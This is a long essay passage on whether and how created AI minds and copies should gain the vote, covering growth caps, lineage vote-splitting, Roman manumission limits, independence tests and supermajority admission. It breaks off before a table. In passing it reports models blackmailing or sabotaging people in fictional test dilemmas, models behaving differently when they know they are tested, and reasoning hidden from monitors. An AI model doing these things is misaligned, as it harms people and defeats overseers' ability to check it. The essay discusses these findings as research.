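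If each voter, including each copy, could add one copy a year, a single person's lineage could outnumber an otherwise unchanged electorate of 100 million after 27 years. If 1% of those voters and all their copies did this, they would have 128 million votes after seven years, against 99 million for everyone else. A limit that sounds strict for one person would therefore do little to stop a small, determined party.

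Growth slows if newcomers have to wait before they can add anyone. Schwitzgebel notes that human babies can't have babies for at least 15 to 20 years. If each voter may add one newcomer a year, and newcomers must wait seven years before they can vote or add anyone, a lineage eventually grows by about 26% a year and doubles every three years. With an eighteen-year wait, it grows by about 13% a year and doubles in just under six years, which is still far faster than any human population grows through births.

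A lifetime limit can be looser than a yearly one, though it sounds stricter. Suppose each voter may add two others, ever. The founder adds two, they add four, and after ten rounds the lineage has 2,047 members. The limit sets no minimum time between rounds. If admission takes a day and every newcomer immediately adds two more, the lineage passes 100 million in 26 days. With a seven-year wait between rounds, the same growth takes 182 years.

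A lifetime limit caps the total only if each voter adds, on average, less than one other. In Schwitzgebel's example, an AI person named Shriya creates a child with her partner, Alaleh. If every new voter needed two sponsors, such as a couple like this, and each voter could sponsor only once, 100 million founders could add 50 million voters, who could add 25 million more, and so on. The number of new voters would approach 100 million without exceeding it. Founders and newcomers would have the same right to sponsor, which is unusual among rules that protect the founders' share. But each round would admit half as many minds as the one before, so eventually almost nobody would be admitted.

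### A limit that only founders may use

If only founders may add voters, growth in the electorate can't compound. If each founder may add at most k voters, created minds can make up at most k/(1 + k) of the electorate, as long as the founders stay on the roll.

The limit also restricts creator capture, because a founder who fills every place with loyal copies controls 1 + k votes. Suppose a fraction f of the founders do this and nobody else adds anyone. They win a majority if f(1 + k) > 1 − f, or equivalently if f > 1/(2 + k).

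| Places for each founder, for life | Largest possible share of created voters | Share of founders that could take control |
|---|---|---|
| One for every ten founders | 9% | just under 48% |
| 1 | 50% | just over 33% |
| 3 | 75% | just over 20% |
| 10 | 91% | just over 8% |

Even a strict limit could change a close result. In the earlier example, ten million voters split 52 to 48 against a rich man's tax cut. If each voter could add one copy, the tax cut would pass if just over one in twelve of its supporters did so and none of its opponents did. If copies are expensive to make, the side with more money will probably add more of them.

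The ceiling could also stop limiting the total number of created voters as humans die. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect that artificial persons could survive indefinitely. If every human in each new generation of 100 million got one place, each generation would add another 100 million created voters while the earlier ones remained. The law could avoid this by having children inherit their parents' places, whether or not a created mind already occupied them.

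But if the number of places is fixed, no more created minds can gain the vote once those places are full. In the earlier example of yearly doubling, one million created minds become 12.8 billion in less than fourteen years. A hundred million places would then cover fewer than one in a hundred of them. The founders would also have chosen which minds got in, and would have every reason to choose ones that agreed with them.

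### A limit on the whole lineage

A lineage cap might let each founder and all that founder's descendants share ten votes. Admitted minds could also add voters, but only while their lineage had places left. A hundred million founders and their descendants could then have at most a billion votes, with created minds holding at most 90% of them. The ceiling would be the same if only founders could add voters and each could add nine, but under a lineage cap the founder doesn't control all nine places. A fast copy could use them up before its relatives had decided whether they wanted any.

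Lineages can also mix. Shriya and Alaleh's child combines features of both parents, so it might count as half a place against each parent's lineage. If its descendants kept choosing partners from other lineages, a mind born twenty generations later could have more than a million founders among its ancestors. Officials with complete records could still calculate how many places each lineage had used, but families could not plan around those totals.

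The strictest lineage cap is one vote. *After Alignment*, by RogerDearnaley and Herd, discusses an ethical system in which uploads of human minds get one vote per original human, while AIs and animals get none. If the rich man and his million copies share one vote equally, each has about a millionth of a vote. The tax cut then fails by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million, just as it did before he copied himself. A copy that comes to disagree with him can cast its fraction of the vote for the other side.

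Equal sharing keeps a lineage from swamping other voters, but one member can still swamp another by making more copies. Suppose Shriya makes one copy, Shriya-2, and each has half a vote. If Shriya-2 then makes eight more copies, she and they have nine-tenths of the vote and the original Shriya has one-tenth. The law could instead make each mind share only its own fraction with the copies it makes, so Shriya would keep her half. She would then have nine times as much say as each of the others, although all ten might be nearly identical.

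Under either version, the balance between the founding lineages stays fixed. Results can change when minds change their opinions or when a lineage dies out, but not because anyone new has joined. Every copy gets a ballot, but the electorate is in effect closed to new voting weight. A million copies that have lived apart for fifty years and no longer agree about anything still count together for as much as one human. A newly designed mind has to take its fraction of a vote from its creator or go without. Giving copies more weight as they became more independent would help, but officials would need a way to test their independence.

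Vote-splitting is easier to defend for fresh copies than for new minds that grow up slowly. Humans who could duplicate themselves might well agree to share a vote with their duplicates, but would be much less likely to give up part of their vote each time one of their children turned eighteen.

Schwitzgebel raises a different reason for fractional votes when he asks whether a mind running at a hundredth of human speed would deserve a hundredth of a vote. Giving slow minds less of a vote would stop creators from filling their places with them to save money. But if fast minds also got more votes, a creator could fill one place with a mind running at a thousand times human speed and get a thousand votes.

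### The Roman limit on freeing slaves by will

Roman slave-owners could create citizens. A slave over thirty normally became a citizen if his full legal owner freed him by a formal procedure, such as a will. In 2 BC, under the emperor Augustus, the lex Fufia Caninia limited how many slaves an owner could free by will.

The jurist Gaius gives the scale in *Gai Institutiones* (translated by Poste, 1904). An owner of one or two slaves could free them all. An owner of three to ten could free half, of up to thirty a third, of up to a hundred a quarter, and of up to five hundred a fifth. Nobody could free more than a hundred, so an owner of 5,000 slaves had the same limit as an owner of 500. In the Scottish counties, by contrast, the number of votes a landowner could make kept rising with the value of his land.

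Some owners who wanted to free more slaves than the limit allowed wrote the names in a circle. The law evidently freed slaves in the order listed until it reached the limit, and a circle has no starting point. The Romans responded by freeing none of the slaves in the circle, so the owner's trick kept all of them enslaved. The senate also voided all other schemes for getting around the law.

The limit applied only to wills, so a living owner could free his whole household unless some other rule prevented it. He would then lose their labour himself, whereas if he freed them by will, only his heirs would lose it.

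This difference may explain the law's purpose, which historians still dispute. A few ancient writers complain of owners who freed slaves in their wills to draw a large crowd of mourners to the funeral, so the law may have protected heirs and creditors. It may also have encouraged owners to choose the slaves who were most ready for citizenship. Most scholars now doubt that its main aim was to reduce the total number of freed slaves. We can therefore learn more from the law about how people draft and evade a cap than about whether a cap can protect an electorate.

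### Straw creators, companies and small alterations

The simplest modern way to evade the limit is to use a straw creator, someone who makes a mind on another person's behalf. If every voter has one place, a rich man could pay 400,000 people who weren't going to use theirs $1,000 each to add copies of him, at a total cost of $400 million. Lawmakers could ban the sale of places, but they would have trouble telling a sale from a favour, as the Scottish courts did when landowners transferred estates through obliging friends.

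Officials could instead count every copy against the person it copies, no matter who made it. The rich man might then commission a new design that shares his opinion of taxes and give it away to anyone who wants an AI child. To stop that, officials would have to count minds against their designer. This would also hurt honest parents, because if most AI children started from a few companies' popular models, nearly all of them would be over the limit.

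If companies count as creators, anyone can get a larger allowance by registering another company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that many American states let people form limited liability companies without disclosing the owners. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Changes of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded. The proposal is meant to make someone answerable when AI agents cause harm, but a cap on voters per creator would need much the same records.

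It would be safer to count a company's created minds against the allowance of whoever controls it, rather than those of its owners. Otherwise, a company with a million small shareholders could claim a million allowances, even if one person ran it.

AI agents are harder to trace than companies. A corporation has to register a subsidiary, but as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an AI agent can currently create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which they act. The person legally responsible may not know these agents exist. If officials counted them against his limit whenever they entered the electorate, he could use up his allowance on agents he never ordered, but if officials left them out, he could get around the limit by ordering agents and denying that he had.

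Creators could evade a limit that applied only to copies by altering each copy slightly. Schwitzgebel observes that they could introduce random or deliberate variation, which would blur the line between duplicating a mind and making a new one. A rich man who copied himself could give each copy a different taste in music but leave its views on taxes unchanged. If the law required copies to differ from him in a tenth of their traits, he would change the traits least relevant to voting. It is safer to count both copies and new minds toward the limit, even though vote-splitting seems fairer for copies.

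### Minds that split and merge

All these limits require somebody to count minds. Schwitzgebel argues that what he calls "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will, are a problem for any ethics based on individual rights, because such rights need stable, countable individuals. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that artificial persons might merge with other systems as well as with their own duplicates, so even which lineage a mind belongs to may be unclear.

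Suppose a mind has used up its lifetime allowance and then splits in two. If each successor gets a new allowance, they can obtain more places, and can split again when those allowances run out. To prevent this, the law would have to make every successor inherit its predecessor's record.

If a mind formed by merging two voters kept both their votes, a rich mind could collect votes by absorbing other voters. If it kept only one, the pair would lose a vote by merging, as two people would by marrying if each married couple shared one ballot. One vote still seems right, because only one mind remains.

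Philosophical theories of identity may worsen the problem of counting voters. On the "multiple occupancy" view, associated with David Lewis and Denis Robinson, a person who will later split in two is already two persons, who are in the same place until the split. A mind that will split into a million next year would then already be a million persons, and could perhaps claim a million votes today.

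Noonan, in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends the view against the charge that it conflicts with ordinary ethical thinking. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, find that it has counterintuitive results when combined with the belief that we should maximise the total good, including a new version of the "utility monster", a being whose interests outweigh everyone else's. Whoever is right, election officials couldn't use the view, because the number of votes due today would depend on splits that hadn't happened yet.

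Arbel and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They see no easy way to tell whether this is one agent or eighteen. They propose counting AI systems that pursue one coherent set of goals as a single agent.

They defend this with the case of twins, Anna and Betty, who are each happy as long as either gets what she wants. If the law punishes only one twin, the other carries on and neither is deterred. Two copies like this could also defeat a creator cap if one exceeded the limit and accepted the penalty while the other enjoyed the extra votes. Treating them as one agent makes sense for penalties, but it is a poor way to hand out votes. Humans who want the same things still get a vote each, and a rule that merged them would penalise people for agreeing.

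The law could issue numbered places for voters and let only one running mind hold each. It might then not need to settle how many persons there are. A mind about to split would name its successor in advance, as it would under a waiting period, and the assistant's seventeen copies would never have a place. Officials would count places, much as the Act of 1696 allowed them to count houses instead of judging landowners' motives. The drawback is that every split would leave at least one mind without a vote, even though its claim to one would be as good as its twin's.

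### Minds above the limit

If Shriya makes a hundred copies and the law admits one a year, the last of them waits a century. Under the same rule, the last of Robo-Elon's million duplicates would wait a million years. Most of these copies would have no realistic prospect of voting, and none of them chose to be made.

Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to deter people from making them. They think principles against discriminating between minds may need some restriction so that society can agree on a workable arrangement.

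The objection is that this punishes the copies for what their creator did, since an identical mind with the same moral status could vote if made lawfully. Many legal systems once restricted the rights of children born outside marriage, partly to deter their parents, and most have since abandoned the practice as unjust.

Punishing the creator instead of withholding the minds' votes would be fairer, but it might not work, because a rich creator might pay a large fine to get a million votes. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that minds made to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fear personal punishment, so the law might have to target the goal itself or the minds' creators. Withholding the votes targets the goal, because the creator wanted the votes.

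This suggests a better defence of the limits than deterrence. A child whose father gives her stolen money has to give it back, although she stole nothing. In the same way, the law could take away the creator's gain without blaming the copies. But a copy may have a claim to a vote of its own, which the child never had to the money. The creator also gains less as the copy comes to disagree with him, so this defence supports a long exclusion much better than a lifelong one. It also applies only if the creator did something wrong. If he made the minds legally and they exceeded the number the law would admit, the only reason left is to keep existing voters from being outnumbered, which is a weaker reason for shutting out moral equals.

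Roman law let some freed slaves become citizens without their former owner's permission. Slaves whose owners freed them informally became "Latins", who were free but not citizens. In Poste's translation, Gaius lists several ways for Latins to gain citizenship, including serving six years in the guards at Rome, importing grain to the city for six years in a large ship, and running a mill there for three years. Created minds above the limit could similarly earn a vote through public service, without their creator's permission. But a creator could build a million minds suited to that service, so the rule would limit their numbers only if there were few opportunities to serve.

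## Tests of independence from the creator

A creator cap treats a mind loyal to its creator the same as an independent one, because each takes up one place. An independence test tries to tell them apart. A working test would stop creator capture without limiting how many independent minds could vote. It would not stop newcomers from outnumbering existing voters, since all those with views of their own would pass.

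### Three meanings of independence

A mind is legally and materially independent if nobody owns it and it can refuse its creator's orders without risking deletion, alteration or the loss of the hardware it runs on. It is independent in origin if nobody chose and installed its values. It is independent in conduct if it does not simply copy its creator's votes.

Suppose a company builds a mind to love the party the company supports, then sets it free with money and hardware of its own. Suppose also that a free copy of a rich man who wants a tax cut spends seven years reading about public finance and concludes that his original view was right, and that a young woman votes for her parents' party, which she has heard them praise since she was small.

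| Voter | Legally and materially independent? | Independent in origin? | Independent in conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free mind designed to love its maker's party | Yes | No | No |
| Free copy that still agrees after reflection | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Human child who votes like her parents | Yes, once adult | Yes, on most views | No |

A law that required independence of conduct would disqualify all three, while one that required only legal independence would admit them all, including the mind that a company built as a supporter. To admit the young woman but not the company's mind, the law would have to depend on where their values came from, which is the hardest thing to define and check. Even that test is hard to apply to the copy, because nobody designed its opinions but the rich man knew exactly which opinions he was multiplying.

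### Freedom from the creator's control

Legal and material independence is the easiest kind to check, because most of the evidence lies outside the mind. Officials can ask who owns the hardware, who pays for the electricity, who can edit the mind or switch it off, and whether it could move to another host after a dispute with its creator.

Electoral law has tested voters for independence before. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that very poor men had "no will of their own" and would vote as they were told. His concern was reasonable for tenants who voted in front of their landlords, but the rule punished the tenant for the landlord's power over him. The secret ballot later addressed the same problem by protecting the voter instead.

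Created minds would need more protection than a private voting booth. A creator who can read a mind's memory can find out how it voted, so a secret ballot would require a ban on reading that memory. A creator could also undo a change in the mind's views by restoring it from an earlier backup.

The test also has the unwelcome effect of excluding the minds whose creators treat them worst. A mind that a company owns outright has a strong claim to a say in the law of ownership, but the company would probably control its vote. The sensible response when a mind fails is to free it and then let it vote. But where the law bars AI systems from legal personhood, no mind could own itself or its hardware, so none could pass.

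Even a mind that nobody owns may not want to use its freedom. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes training a language model on four written constitutions, one of them based on Aristotle's account of people suited by nature to serve. That constitution prizes obedience and acceptance of an assigned function. A more capable mind with such a character could own its hardware and still ask its creator how to vote, while the company's free mind wouldn't need to ask. The Scottish trust oath had a similar gap, since a voter who felt bound to his patron by gratitude could swear it truthfully.

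### Voting like a parent

Human children share their parents' politics far more often than they would by chance. In a survey of American parents and their teenagers, the Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that 81% of parents who were or leaned Republican had teenagers who did too. Among Democratic parents, the figure was 89%.

An older study, *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* by M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi (1968), used a stricter measure. Jennings and Niemi interviewed American high-school seniors and their parents in 1965 and sorted them into Democrats, Republicans and independents. They found that 59% of the students were in the same group as their parents, while about 7% supported the opposite party. In most of the remaining pairs, either the student or the parent was an independent.

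The children in both surveys had not really left home when they were questioned, and some will have moved away from their parents' views since. Still, nobody proposes taking the vote from people who agree with their parents, so it is hard to see why agreement with its creator should alone disqualify a copy that has thought the matter over.

A test of conduct would also take a long time. Suppose a child agrees with her parents in 85% of elections, roughly the middle of Pew's two figures, and that each election is a separate decision. The chance that she agrees with them ten times running is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. So after ten elections, about one such child in five would have voted exactly as a puppet would. The true proportion is higher, because party loyalty carries over from one election to the next. Officials also couldn't check votes without abolishing the secret ballot.

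Examiners might put a candidate through mock elections or question it about policy. A creator could prepare for that by building a mind that disagrees with him on most subjects but shares his view on tax. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In an online discussion of copied minds, one participant suggested admitting copies once they had shown that they shared the population's values. Another replied that a hostile program could learn to imitate a typical citizen.

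A better conduct test would vary what the creator appears to want. If officials told a mind that its creator had changed sides and the mind changed sides too, they would have found deference. The reflective copy would presumably keep supporting the tax cut, but so would a mind built to love tax cuts for their own sake. The test therefore can't distinguish a conviction that a mind reached itself from one that a designer put there.

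### Values that somebody else chose

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known argument that design itself threatens a person's independence. *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, is about parents who choose their children's genes. Parents have always tried to shape their children, but largely by talking to them, so a child can argue back and later reject her parents' plans. Habermas argues that she can't contest a genetic design in this way, because her parents settle it before she exists. She may then find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He exempts treatment that prevents serious disease, since her parents can reasonably assume she would have agreed to it.

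One reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, so a woman who is musical by chance had no more say in it than one who is musical by design. Another is that the effects of upbringing, such as a childhood accent or religion, can be just as hard to undo. Genes are also a weak tool for this purpose, since no gene makes a person vote for a particular party.

The last reply may not help with created minds, because training might produce loyalty to a party directly. The comparison with upbringing helps more. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider the objection that an AI system's training makes its values somebody else's. They answer that education also limits which ways of life a human finds attractive or even intelligible, and that humans count as autonomous because they can revise what they were taught, though sometimes only with great effort. They suggest that artificial persons might find this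 easier.

That moves the question from how a mind got its values to whether it can now change them, which seems like progress. Emma, the brain emulation in Bradley and Saad's example, was given an aversion to reflecting on her values by her makers, and she would clearly fail the test until somebody removed it. The test is less helpful with a mind that reflects freely and reliably arrives at the values its designer intended.

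Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is about just such a person. In a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years' time. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a fertilised egg will bring it about, and she makes that egg. It grows into Ernie, a sane and thoughtful man who has never met her. Thirty years later he weighs his options carefully and does what she planned. The argument then runs:

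1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any way that matters from an ordinary person in a universe of that kind.
3. So nobody in such a universe acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism have to reject one of the premises. John Martin Fischer rejects the first. He argues that if an ordinary man who deliberates as Ernie does is free, then so is Ernie, and that what somebody intended thirty years earlier makes no difference. Others reject the second premise and say it matters whether another agent aimed at the result.

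If Fischer is right, and the company's mind is as free as anyone when it thinks about politics and chooses the company's party, then its own claim to a vote is as good as Ernie's. But if Diana made a million Ernies before an election, she would still decide the result, as the rich man does with his million copies.

This suggests that independence of origin is mainly a question about the creator, and whether it chose the opinions of a large number of voters. If it did, that doesn't show that anything is wrong with the voters. A couple who somehow designed one daughter to share their politics would have done something creepy, but they would have gained only one vote, while a company that did it a million times could gain enough votes to choose the government.

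A law that denied the vote to any mind with installed values would also exclude one whose makers had taught it to be honest and non-violent, while admitting one whose character was an accident. AI developers install values on purpose, because a machine without them may be dangerous. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual methods, such as surveillance and changing a system's goals, could seriously wrong a mind that matters morally, but they don't recommend building wholly unaligned systems instead.

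The law could rule out only installed loyalties to a party or person and installed positions on disputed questions. It would be hard to separate these from other installed values. For example, a company that wanted a tax cut could teach its minds a deep respect for private property without ever mentioning tax.

### Whether language models share their makers' politics

Current language models, the only minds or near-minds that companies mass-produce, offer some evidence about how much of a creator's outlook ends up in what it creates. But they are a poor stand-in for future voters, and most of the studies tested models that are now old.

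Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a fresh conversation and asked how favourable it was. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among American models, Google's gave higher ratings to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's gave higher ratings to figures associated with national sovereignty.

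The title slightly overstates the evidence. Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another and did not measure what anyone at the companies believed. They found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models close to xAI's, and Meta's close to Google's, but most people would not have grouped the companies that way based on their founders' politics. They also did not try to identify the causes, so a model's views might have come from its training text without anybody choosing them.

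In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for the cause by comparing two versions of seven small models, each from a different company. One version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also been through post-training, in which a company shapes how the model responds. They asked both versions which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute.

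Before post-training, most of the models were nearly neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's home. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese ones became more favourable. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. But with only seven models, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

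*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on China when it tested nine models on 24 issues. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government, and the others mostly took the opposite side.

The resemblance is much weaker in domestic politics. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six companies' models write essays, speeches and posts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and the French company Mistral had similar profiles, each with an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other models. No model was significantly closer to one Swedish party than to another. A Chinese company and an American one had apparently produced models with much the same opinions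 about Swedish policy, probably without intending to.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception, with an average correlation of 0.63. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored +1.2 for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged almost exactly zero. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that some evaluations have put Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it the only right-leaning one of eight. These conflicting findings make it hard to attribute Grok's answers to Musk's politics.

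Bruinsma and colleagues also asked the models for texts that took a particular side. On average, the models complied at least 83% of the time when asked to argue in favour and at least 97% when asked to argue against. So whoever writes the prompt has far more influence over the result than the company that made the model. In an election this would be worse than loyalty to a creator, because a mind that argues for whatever the last person requested has no opinion of its own to vote on.

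### How precisely training can set values

A creator who wants a million reliable voters must install opinions that last. *POW* (2025), a study of the most extreme positions that models will take, describes earlier work by David Rozado, who shifted models' political output by training them further on politically slanted text. Shifting the output is fairly easy, but it is harder to make the change hold in situations that the training didn't cover.

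*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts by the AI company Anthropic to stop older versions of its model, Claude, from blackmailing or sabotaging people in fictional dilemmas. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical problems worked as well as training it on a much larger set of practice dilemmas, although the model itself faced no dilemma in the advice examples.

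Small details mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of principles, and when they left out this step, the rate was 19%. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the model's behaviour in separate audits.

That last finding makes independence harder to test. A creator who knew roughly what the examiners would ask could train a mind to pass, and the mind might be no more independent afterwards. Officials would have to keep the questions secret and change them often. The finding about reasons also makes testing harder. A creator would probably do better to teach his minds why the tax cut is right than to drill them in voting for it, and those minds could then defend their opinion in an interview as well as the reflective copy could.

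In December 2026, Lindsey, the head of a related effort at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If future minds are like this, a creator's influence over his voters may weaken once they meet circumstances he didn't train them for, which would make a waiting period more useful. But for the same reason, a mind that behaves independently during an examination may not do so elsewhere.

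Officials might want to inspect a model's values instead of relying on an interview. For now, a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest places to look, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so his team is putting more work into methods that read a model's internal activity.

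Even if those methods eventually worked perfectly, they would show that a mind favors a certain party but might not show whether someone had deliberately trained it to. Officials would need the training records to find that out, and the creator would usually be the one keeping them.

### Discounts for similar voters

A different approach gives less weight to voters who are too alike, without trying to find out why they agree. Puja Ohlhaver, Glen Weyl and Vitalik Buterin proposed something like this in *Decentralized Society* (2022), a paper about online communities in which one person can open many accounts. Members would hold digital credentials showing, for example, where they had studied or worked. If the supporters of a proposal had very similar credentials, each of their votes would count for less.

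A simple formula in the same spirit uses a similarity score for each pair of voters, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Each voter's score with herself is 1. A voter's weight is 1 divided by the sum of her scores with everyone in the electorate, herself included. If there are ten voters and every pair has the same score s, each voter's weight is 1/(1 + 9s).

| Similarity between any two of the ten | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
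|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 0 (nothing in common) | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Ten identical voters share one vote, while ten voters with nothing in common get one each. For exact copies, this gives the same result as splitting a vote within a lineage, but officials don't need to trace descent, and copies gain weight as they become less similar. If the similarity between the ten copies fell to 0.5, their combined weight would nearly double.

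The formula does badly in a large electorate, where everyone is a little like everyone else. Suppose the electorate is the rich man's million copies and the ten million original voters, and any two people who aren't copies of each other have a similarity of 0.1. An ordinary voter's scores add up to about 1.1 million. A copy's add up to about 2 million, half from the other copies and half from the original voters. Each copy therefore still counts 55% as much as an ordinary voter. The million copies are worth about 550,000 ordinary votes, and the tax cut passes by roughly 5.35 million to 5.2 million.

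Officials could fix this by ignoring any similarity below, say, 0.9. The copies would then share a single vote, but a creator who reduced their similarity to 0.89 would receive a full vote for each.

In an online discussion, somebody suggested weighting the votes of copied minds by how far a computer could compress the minds together, so that near-duplicates would count for little. The objection, which also defeats a cap on copies alone, was that a creator could randomly change the traits he doesn't care about and keep the rest.

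To block this trick, officials could measure only traits that affect how people vote. The simplest such trait is the vote itself, but using it would make every election a tie. If everyone on the same side of the tax question had a similarity of 1 and everyone on opposite sides had a similarity of 0, the 5.2 million opponents would have a combined weight of one, and so would the 4.8 million supporters.

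Any broader measure penalises people for honest agreement. The votes of a small religious community, or of a minority that votes together because the majority has treated it badly, would count for less than those of people who have less in common. Such groups often have the greatest need to act together. Models from rival companies would also be penalised, since in the Swedish study they resembled one another closely, although no single creator had planned it.

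Somebody also has to decide which traits count. A commenter in another discussion of copied minds argued that if a government dictates how children must differ from their parents so that they will vote differently, it might as well abolish voting and set the policy itself. This objection is stronger against a rule that requires disagreement about tax than against one that counts shared employers, but no choice of traits is entirely neutral. A governing party would have an interest in choosing traits that made its opponents appear too alike.

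A similarity discount is probably safest when used only to trigger an investigation. If a million newcomers held nearly identical opinions, officials would have good reason to investigate who made them, even if it would be unfair to cut their votes on that evidence alone.

### Whether examining a citizen's mind is an insult

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's objection to testing a candidate's inner states could also apply to an independence test. They argue that requiring people to pass a test of their sense of justice before voting would insult them, even if almost everyone passed. They draw on the idea that respect means treating other people's minds as closed to inspection and judging them by what they do. They also point to the long history of denying that some groups were really rational, despite all appearances, and to the unfairness of placing the burden of proof on the excluded.

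They mainly object to testing whether an AI system has experiences, which they think has no bearing on citizenship. An independence test at least concerns something relevant. In a footnote they accept that thorough testing could show whether an AI system has the moral capacities of a person. But they reject making a candidate prove this in order to count as a person. Their objection would apply to an interview about a mind's values, or a scan of them, if the mind had to undergo it before it could vote.

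American history lends the worry some support. Southern states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and the tests worked because officials had so much discretion over whom to pass. An official who decides whether a mind's opinions are truly its own would have even more discretion. Many countries do require immigrants to pass a language or civics test before becoming citizens, and most people don't consider that a serious affront, but those tests measure an applicant's knowledge, not her political loyalties.

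A thorough examination might deceive the candidate as well as insult it. An electoral commission that wanted to know how a mind would really vote would be tempted to place it secretly in simulated situations, as OpenMind does with Emma.

It would be much less insulting to the created minds if officials examined their creator instead. They could ask what he trained the minds to want, how many he made, whether he can still alter them, and who paid. A creator has no right to keep such things private when he is adding a million people to the electoral roll. Humans would probably accept the same rule for themselves. If a clinic had given a million babies a party loyalty before birth, the public would want to investigate the clinic, and few people would want to question each of them at eighteen.

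This wouldn't spare the minds from examination entirely. If an investigation showed that a creator had installed a party loyalty in his million minds, they would all lose their votes, including any that had outgrown it. Those minds would need some kind of examination to show that they had changed. But a mind that asks for a hearing to clear itself is in a different position from one that must submit to a hearing before anyone has found a reason to doubt it.

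## Admission by supermajority of existing voters

Under an independence test, officials decide which created minds are controlled by their creators. Supermajority admission leaves that judgement to the existing voters, who can refuse any mind they distrust without proving anything about it. Many constitutions require supermajorities for changes that are hard to undo. Admitting voters is hard to undo because the new voters take part in every later decision, including whom to admit next.

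### Who votes, and on what

A two-thirds threshold can mean two-thirds of the votes cast or two-thirds of everyone on the roll. If it means votes cast and only half the electorate turns out, a third of the electorate can admit a created mind, which suits a creator with well-organised supporters. Two-thirds of the roll is much harder to reach, and at 60% turnout even a unanimous yes vote would fail.

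The law must also specify whether people vote on individuals or on classes. Spending one minute on each of Robo-Elon's million duplicates would take a voter more than eight years of full-time work. A single vote on a class, such as all brain emulations, would take an afternoon, but anyone who could make another emulation afterward could make another voter. Voting on a numbered batch avoids both problems, although a batch can still mix independent minds with puppets.

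The law must specify whether newly admitted minds can vote on later admissions. If only founders can, created minds never gain control of admissions. But human founders die, so a shrinking group would make the decision unless their children inherited the right. The admitted minds would also be able to vote on everything except admissions.

### A hundred founders and fifty allies

Suppose there are 100 founders, admission requires two-thirds of all voters, and newcomers vote on later admissions. A faction of 67 founders has just enough votes to admit 50 created minds that share its views, giving it 117 of 150 votes, or 78%. The other 33 founders fall from 33% of the electorate to 22% without anyone changing sides.

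The faction could already admit anyone it liked, but a single defection would have cost it that power. Now it needs 100 votes to admit someone, and it can lose 17 supporters and still have them. It also holds more than three-quarters of the vote, so it can amend the constitution alone if that is the threshold. By admitting enough allies, it can reach any threshold short of unanimity. Reaching nine-tenths, for example, would take 230 allies.

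A smaller faction can do the same with help from a few other voters. Sixty founders can't admit anyone alone, but they might persuade seven others to accept 20 of their allies, perhaps in return for a favour. The faction would then hold 80 of 120 votes, exactly two-thirds, and would no longer need the seven. Letting only founders vote on admissions would stop the 60 from admitting more allies without help, but the faction would keep its larger majority in ordinary elections.

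The rule works best in an evenly divided electorate. In the earlier example, 4.8 million of ten million voters supported the rich man's tax cut. He would need about 6.7 million votes to admit his million copies, so nearly 1.9 million opponents of the tax cut would have to join his supporters. Most would presumably refuse, because the copies' votes would give the tax cut a majority.

The two sides might instead agree to admit equal numbers of each other's allies. American politicians have made similar bargains over new states, as when Congress paired Maine with Missouri in 1820 to keep the balance between free and slave states. If each side in the tax dispute admitted ten million loyal minds, the tax cut would still fail by 400,000 votes. But the newcomers would cast 20 million of the 30 million votes, and if each bloc had a single creator, the two creators could outvote all the original voters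 whenever they agreed.

The threshold also determines when created minds that vote together can block further admissions, and when they can admit new voters on their own. The numbers below are for 100 founders who all stay on the roll.

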